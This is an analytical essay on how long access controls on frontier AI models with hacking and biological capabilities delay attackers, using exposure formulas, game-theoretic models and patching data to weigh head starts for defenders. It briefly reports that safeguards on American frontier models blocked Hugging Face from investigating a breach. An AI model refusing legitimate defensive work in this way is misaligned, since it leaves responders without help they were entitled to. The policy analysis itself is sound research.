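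When Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, it used GLM-5.2 because safeguards kept American frontier models from helping, according to Axios. Requests to examine an attack can be hard for a classifier to distinguish from requests to prepare one. Hugging Face could switch to an open model during an emergency because it had the hardware and staff, which many hospitals and town councils lack.

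Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should instead put their effort into better security for public and private systems. That is a good argument against relying on controls for years, but a weaker one against using them to gain a few months, because those months are meant for improving security. jyn also wants the industry to fix its flaws quickly, and proposes using frontier models to do it in the time that's left.

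Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3 before everyone else, which suggests that it sees some value in a head start. Its dispute with Anthropic is therefore partly about how long vetted access should last. A browser that updates weekly can ship two rounds of fixes in two weeks, but that is far too little time to find thousands of flaws in software that changes slowly, fix them and distribute the fixes.

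The objection that vetted access excludes most defenders is also stronger for some software than for others. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, all its users benefit, including those who could never have joined Glasswing. A small group with access to the best model can therefore protect a very large number of people if it covers the software they share. It can't do much for a company's own website, a hospital's badly configured network or a small software library that nobody in the group has looked at. The owners of those systems have to find the problems themselves, and many of them got an unrestricted model on the same day as the attackers.

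## When a delay reduces harm and when it only postpones it

Access controls gave Glasswing's members nearly five months before attackers could download a comparable model. Whether such a delay prevents attacks or only postpones them depends on how long defenders need to secure their systems. A browser developer may need weeks, while the owner of a power station may need years.

### Months of exposure

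Suppose a hosted model shows a dangerous new capability, and defenders need A months from that warning to get their defences in place. Attackers get the capability without controls L months after the warning, where L is the lag for the hardware they can use. Exposure lasts from the day attackers have the capability until the day the defences are ready:

exposure = the larger of 0 and A − L

If the developer had published the weights on the first day, L would be zero and the exposure would last for all A months. Here is what a lag of five months changes:

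| Time defenders need (A) | Exposure with no lag | Exposure with a five-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| They never manage it | Permanent | Permanent, starting 5 months later |

The five-month lag gives defenders who need three months enough time to prepare, and a longer lag wouldn't help them. Defenders who need a year are exposed for five fewer months, and each extra month of lag would shorten their exposure by another month.

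If no defence ever arrives, a delay postpones the harm without ending it, but it can still help, depending on the attacker. A ransomware gang that hits ten companies a month will hit fifty fewer if it starts five months late, provided that something unrelated to the delay, such as an arrest, eventually stops it. A spy agency with a fixed list of targets will still reach all of them, five months later. For a company that loses $10 million five months from now instead of today, the delay is worth about $200,000 at 5% annual interest, or 2% of the loss. Five months matter far more when lives are at stake, and they also leave time for an unplanned defence.

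The model oversimplifies by assuming that all defences arrive on the same day. Some owners fix their systems in the first week and some never do. The value of a month's delay therefore depends on how many fixes people finish during that month. Delay helps a lot while thousands of organisations are installing updates, but very little once only the owners who ignore updates are left.

### The chance of being ready in time

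Neither side finishes on a known date, either. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats both finishing times as random. A developer gives its model to selected defenders, who take 1/μ years on average to turn it into working protection. Sophisticated attackers look for a substitute, for example by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign one, and take 1/λ years on average. After τ years the developer releases the model to everyone. The head start succeeds only if the protection is working before the attackers have a substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is:

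μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The part before the multiplication sign is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

Commey uses λ = 0.95 as a baseline, which means attackers need a little over a year on average. With that value, the formula gives:

| Average time to deploy protection | 5-month window | 10-month window | No time limit |
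|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months (μ = 5) | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 55% | 68% | 72% |
| 1 year (μ = 1) | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 16% | 24% | 34% |

With a five-month window, defenders who take 4.8 months on average to deploy succeed 55% of the time, and those who take two years succeed 16% of the time. Halving the deployment time helps both groups more than doubling the window. For the faster group, it raises the success rate to 77%, compared with 68% for a ten-month window.

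Slow defenders would do badly even against attackers who could not find a substitute. Setting λ to zero raises the two success rates only to 65% and 19%. These rates are also a useful upper limit for hosted developers, whose window closes when another company publishes an equally good open model. The baseline value of λ already includes foreign releases, so combining it with a five-month limit partly counts the same event twice.

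The formula probably overestimates how many slow defenders finish in time. It assumes that a defender is equally likely to finish in any given week, so a few of those who need two years on average finish within a month. With fixed durations, no defender who needs two years would be ready after five months, while 68% of those who need 4.8 months would beat the attackers. Real projects probably fall between the formula's assumption and a fixed duration, since replacing a hospital's network takes a long time even when nothing goes wrong.

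Restriction can also delay defenders longer than attackers. In Commey's baseline, defenders outside the selected group take 17 months on average to find a substitute for the restricted model, compared with under 13 months for sophisticated attackers. After a year, 61% of the attackers have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders do, so publishing the model then would help a larger share of the defenders than of the attackers. Commey proves that restriction gives attackers this advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

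That doesn't settle whether publishing would be better. Opportunistic attackers, who wouldn't have stolen or distilled anything, get almost the full benefit of a public release. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, publishing adds 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders.

The rates in this model are illustrative, not estimated from data. To see how much the assumptions matter, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was the best policy in 44% of the combinations, followed by giving defenders a head start (31%), permanent control (18%) and publishing with minimal restrictions (7%). When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent control rose to 32%, almost level with publishing with safeguards. These percentages are shares of the combinations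 tested and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right.

Permanent control was the best policy in 2.5% of cases where opportunistic misuse did little harm, and in 38% of cases where it did the most. So the case for controls depends heavily on whether unskilled people, whom controls delay the longest, are the main danger.

### The precedent of software disclosure

Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it at once, which warns users and attackers alike, or keep it secret until the vendor has a fix. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets a protected period and a vendor who decides how fast to write the patch. The best policy in their model was a deadline between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. The deadline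 gives the vendor time to work, and the threat of publication makes it work faster. Google and others now commonly give vendors 90 days, sometimes with another 30.

The most important lesson for AI models is that the delay worked because somebody had to act before it ended. Keeping a model private puts no such pressure on software vendors. Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source programs covered. Planners can roughly predict, but not choose, when an open model will catch up. Open models have recently trailed hosted ones by four to seven months at hacking, so a government could tell the makers of critical software to release their fixes within four months.

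*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that disclosure deadlines depend on. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must be able to patch it before someone else finds it, and users must have time to install the published patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. AI weakens all three, because it makes flaws easier to find and cuts the time between patch and attack to hours.

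Making flaws easier to find also strengthens the case for publishing fixes. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a vendor, its users and a hacker, and finds that disclosing a flaw through an update can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. An update may reveal a flaw that the hacker would never have found through a difficult search, but when searching is easy, the hacker would probably have found some flaw anyway, so disclosing this one gives the hacker little extra help.

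Since disclosure deadlines no longer protect defenders as well as they did, Landolt and colleagues ask whether the timing of a model's release could protect them instead. They model each flaw as a race in weekly rounds between a defender, who has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, and an attacker, who has to find the flaw and build an exploit. For Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate weekly chances of 31% for finding a flaw, 31% for writing the patch and 37% for testing it successfully, compared with 26% for building an exploit.

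Adding up the average waits shows why the order of access matters:

| Who has which model | Defender ships the fix after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both attackers and defenders speeds up both, but attackers gain more, mainly because the model's biggest improvement is at building exploits. Landolt and colleagues put Opus 4.6's chance of building one at only 14% per week. Giving Mythos Preview only to defenders puts them ahead, but a two-week lead doesn't prevent every attack, because users take about nine more weeks to install the fix, based on a software industry average of 63 days.

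In the full game, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, or 168 days. Little can be concluded from how close this is to the 143 days between the model's announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The best head start fell to 12 weeks when the game had one flaw instead of two, and real software has thousands. The weekly chances came from five instances of GPT-5.1 playing security experts. The game also assumes that attackers stay at the level of Opus 4.6 until the company releases the new model, so no open model can end the head start early.

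The ranking of policies is more convincing than the number of days. When Landolt and colleagues randomly varied the estimated probabilities, giving defenders a head start beat both releasing the model immediately and withholding it from everyone in 80% to 95% of cases.

### How long different defences take

For software flaws, defenders need time to produce a fix and then to get users to install it. AI has made the search for flaws much faster, but Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the bottleneck is now checking reports and shipping fixes. They break down the cost of each confirmed flaw like this:

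cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ number of reports that are genuine

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 flaw reports at $1 each, and checking each one takes an hour of an expert's time at $100. If half the reports are genuine, each confirmed flaw costs $202. If only 5% are, each costs $2,020. In either case, making the AI free would save only about 1%, far less than reducing false alarms would.

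Mozilla shows how quickly a well-staffed developer can fix bugs. It reported that Mythos Preview had found 271 bugs for Firefox 150, and it rated 180 of them as high severity. In April 2026, it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Pesoli and colleagues warn that volunteer-run open-source projects can't expand like this, because AI-written reports can multiply while the number of reviewers stays the same.

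Installing the fixes takes longer, and has recently become slower still. In Verizon's annual study of security breaches, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted research, so the surge did not cause this slowdown.

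On these figures, a five-month delay is probably about enough for software with an active developer and attentive users. Shipping a fix takes ten weeks and installing it takes 43 days, which is under four months in total. But organisations often fail to fix even flaws that criminals are exploiting, and for them the delay mostly postpones the attack. A longer delay wouldn't help much unless something else made them act, such as a regulator, an insurer or a supplier that installs updates automatically.

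Old infrastructure is harder to fix because operators of power stations and waterworks often keep control equipment for decades and can't restart it whenever an update comes out. Some of it no longer gets updates. Good figures on how long operators would need to prepare for AI-assisted attacks are hard to find, but replacing equipment across an industry surely takes years. If it takes five, a five-month lag before open models catch up shortens the time operators are exposed by only 8%.

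However, the time required depends on which defence an operator chooses. If the same operator could disconnect the old equipment from the internet in three months, the five-month lag would be long enough to protect it from remote attacks before an open model arrived. Warnings about new capabilities are therefore most useful to infrastructure operators if they lead to quick, partial measures such as disconnecting equipment, practising manual operation and keeping backups offline. Operators can replace the equipment later.

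Open models already provide much of the capability needed for fraud, including writing convincing messages in any language, so controls on this year's best hosted models do little to keep scammers from using AI. Bengio and colleagues find that scams and blackmail using AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years and haven't completely changed how they operate. That's some evidence that a capability can spread without disaster, although ordinary scams worked well enough before AI that criminals may have had little reason to change.

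A company can adopt some defences against fraud within a week, such as requiring staff to phone a known number before paying a new account. Changes to a payment system take much longer. Visa announced in August 2011 that it would push American shops to accept chip cards. From October 2015, most shops that didn't accept them were liable for certain kinds of fraud, but petrol stations had until 2021. If a defence takes four years to put in place, a five-month lag removes about a tenth of the exposure.

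A biological attack could be catastrophic, and the defences against it are slow to prepare. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines. The first covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Developers can't start on a specific vaccine after a warning about AI, because nobody knows which pathogen an attacker would choose. The warning can only prompt governments to pay for defences that work against many pathogens, or for factories that could make a new vaccine quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make society resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested.

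The delay for biological advice may also have ended. When OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in early 2025, it said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. By August 2025, its open-weight gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of troubleshooting lab work. If that test measures the right skill, the delay lasted about six months, which is too short for most of these defences.

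### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues for making the most of such delays without trying to make them permanent. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

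A government that wants to track the most advanced AI can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters, because the leading models keep getting more expensive to train. But keeping people from building AI with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because that ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. If the cost fell sixfold each year, a $600 million model would cost about $77,000 after five years, and preventing anyone from building it would mean watching a very large number of people.

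Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Toner expects permanent restrictions on AI to become similarly invasive and increasingly ineffective.

Toner supports temporary restrictions, including the current practice of keeping the best models private while open ones catch up. Better forecasts can also lengthen the buffer by letting defenders start preparing sooner. Suppose defenders need twelve months to prepare and open models lag hosted ones by five months. Defenders who start when the hosted model is released are exposed for seven months, but a forecast four months before the release cuts that to three. The forecast reduces exposure as much as four extra months of lag would,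 without restricting anyone's access. Companies often have a model for months before they release it, so they could give defenders some of this warning by telling them what it can do.

The strongest objection is that the buffers are too short for the work they are meant to allow. Toner assumed that a capability often takes a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. The lag is now closer to one year for models that fit on one graphics card, and about half that for larger open models. The work Toner lists includes teaching infrastructure operators about AI-driven attacks and helping them rework their security, which is hard to imagine finishing in six months. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the adaptation too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already downloaded much better at hacking.

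Even a short buffer is worth using well, but stricter controls would have to last for years to give the slowest defences enough time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a crucial complement to limits on what models can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the present as a narrow window in which societies can prepare while the threats from open models are still comparatively limited, and warns against treating preparation as a replacement for governing AI.

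The bigger weakness of this strategy is that nobody has to carry it out, and a delay that defenders don't use only postpones the harm. In Verizon's latest data, organisations took longer to install fixes than in the year before, although they already knew that criminals were exploiting many of the flaws.

### Where restricted users go

Another objection to restrictions is that people get around them in ways that are harder to monitor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. Some users turn to unofficial tools, others depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others choose providers that Western governments don't regulate.

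Gomes supports this with the case of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and which the US Justice Department broke up. Gomes also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools.

This evidence is weaker than it looks for the question of misuse. The smugglers evaded the controls, but they had to falsify paperwork and risk prosecution to get chips that others could simply buy, so the controls did make chips harder to obtain. Many of the prohibited public tools that employees used are hosted services such as ChatGPT, where the developer can still watch for misuse even if the employer can't.

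The argument also holds only if a displaced attacker is as dangerous as one who stayed. Someone who leaves a monitored hosted model for an open one gets a model that is several months behind, and that lag is the delay that controls on hosted models provide. Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on hosted models anyway, because dedicated teams watch for them and cut them off. If so, the controls work as intended on the people they reach, but they don't prevent much harm if those attackers are content with a weaker model.

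Gomes's argument about legitimate users outside the richest countries is stronger. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with the GPUs that AI needs. For much of the world, downloading a model that someone else trained is the most practical way to have AI that no foreign company can switch off. Banning open weights would take that option away from honest users, but determined criminals would keep the copies they already had.

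Keeping a company's own best model hosted doesn't have this effect, as long as other developers keep publishing. Gomes's case is therefore much stronger against banning open models than against checking who uses the strongest hosted ones. It also suggests pairing every restriction with a legitimate way to get access. For example, Commey proposes an emergency mode in which a hosted developer lifts its refusals for a known incident responder, who works on a single case in an isolated workspace, with logs that would reveal any tampering.

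Gomes's main alternative is to build controls into chips so that they could verify what they are running, with an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. This would take years to set up and wouldn't cover the gaming cards people already own. Gomes acknowledges the problem of older hardware, and Toner doubts that such features would stop terrorists. Hardware controls may still be useful against someone who needs hundreds of data-centre chips.

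### When one event is irreversible

So far, each month of exposure has meant another month of ordinary attacks, but a single attack could be severe enough to outweigh all the others. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

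For this kind of harm, even a delay that brings no new defences can matter a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a certain model would add a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. Publishing it five months later would mean about 4,200 fewer expected deaths by any given later date. A delay that hardly matters for credit card fraud could therefore matter for a pandemic. If no defence were ever found, the attack would become almost certain over several centuries either way, and the delay would only have postponed it, but in practice people would have a long time to find a defence first.

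Waiting also keeps more options open. A company can publish a model's weights next year if the danger turns out to be small, but it can't take them back once they're published. This is a good reason to wait for better evidence when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

The objection to strict controls is that they take a lot of effort and may not work. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even then, enforcement was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be tracked, whereas model weights are a file that anyone can copy.

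The eventual release of equivalent open models is a strong objection to trying to control weights forever, but a much weaker one to controlling the physical steps of an attack. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, and may need to order DNA from a company that can check what the sequence is for. These checks don't depend on which model gave the advice, so they would keep working after an equivalent open model came out. A delay is most valuable if governments use it to make the checks universal, since an attacker may need only one company that doesn't screen its orders.

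How dangerous it is to publish a model therefore depends on how well society has prepared. Z.ai accepts this principle in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework recommends weighing what a model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it against society's ability to withstand the harm. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could become acceptable once defences improve. If a model crosses one of the framework's red lines, such as those for biological threats, the developer should suspend its release.

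That would turn a fixed delay into one that lasts until the defences are ready, which the slowest cases need. But the framework leaves the decision to each developer's overall judgement and gives no measure of when society is ready. It also suggests lighter treatment for models well below the frontier because they add little to what is already available. Developers could use that argument for one release after another, and according to the framework, small increases in risk can add up. The hold also works only if every developer with a comparable model keeps to it.
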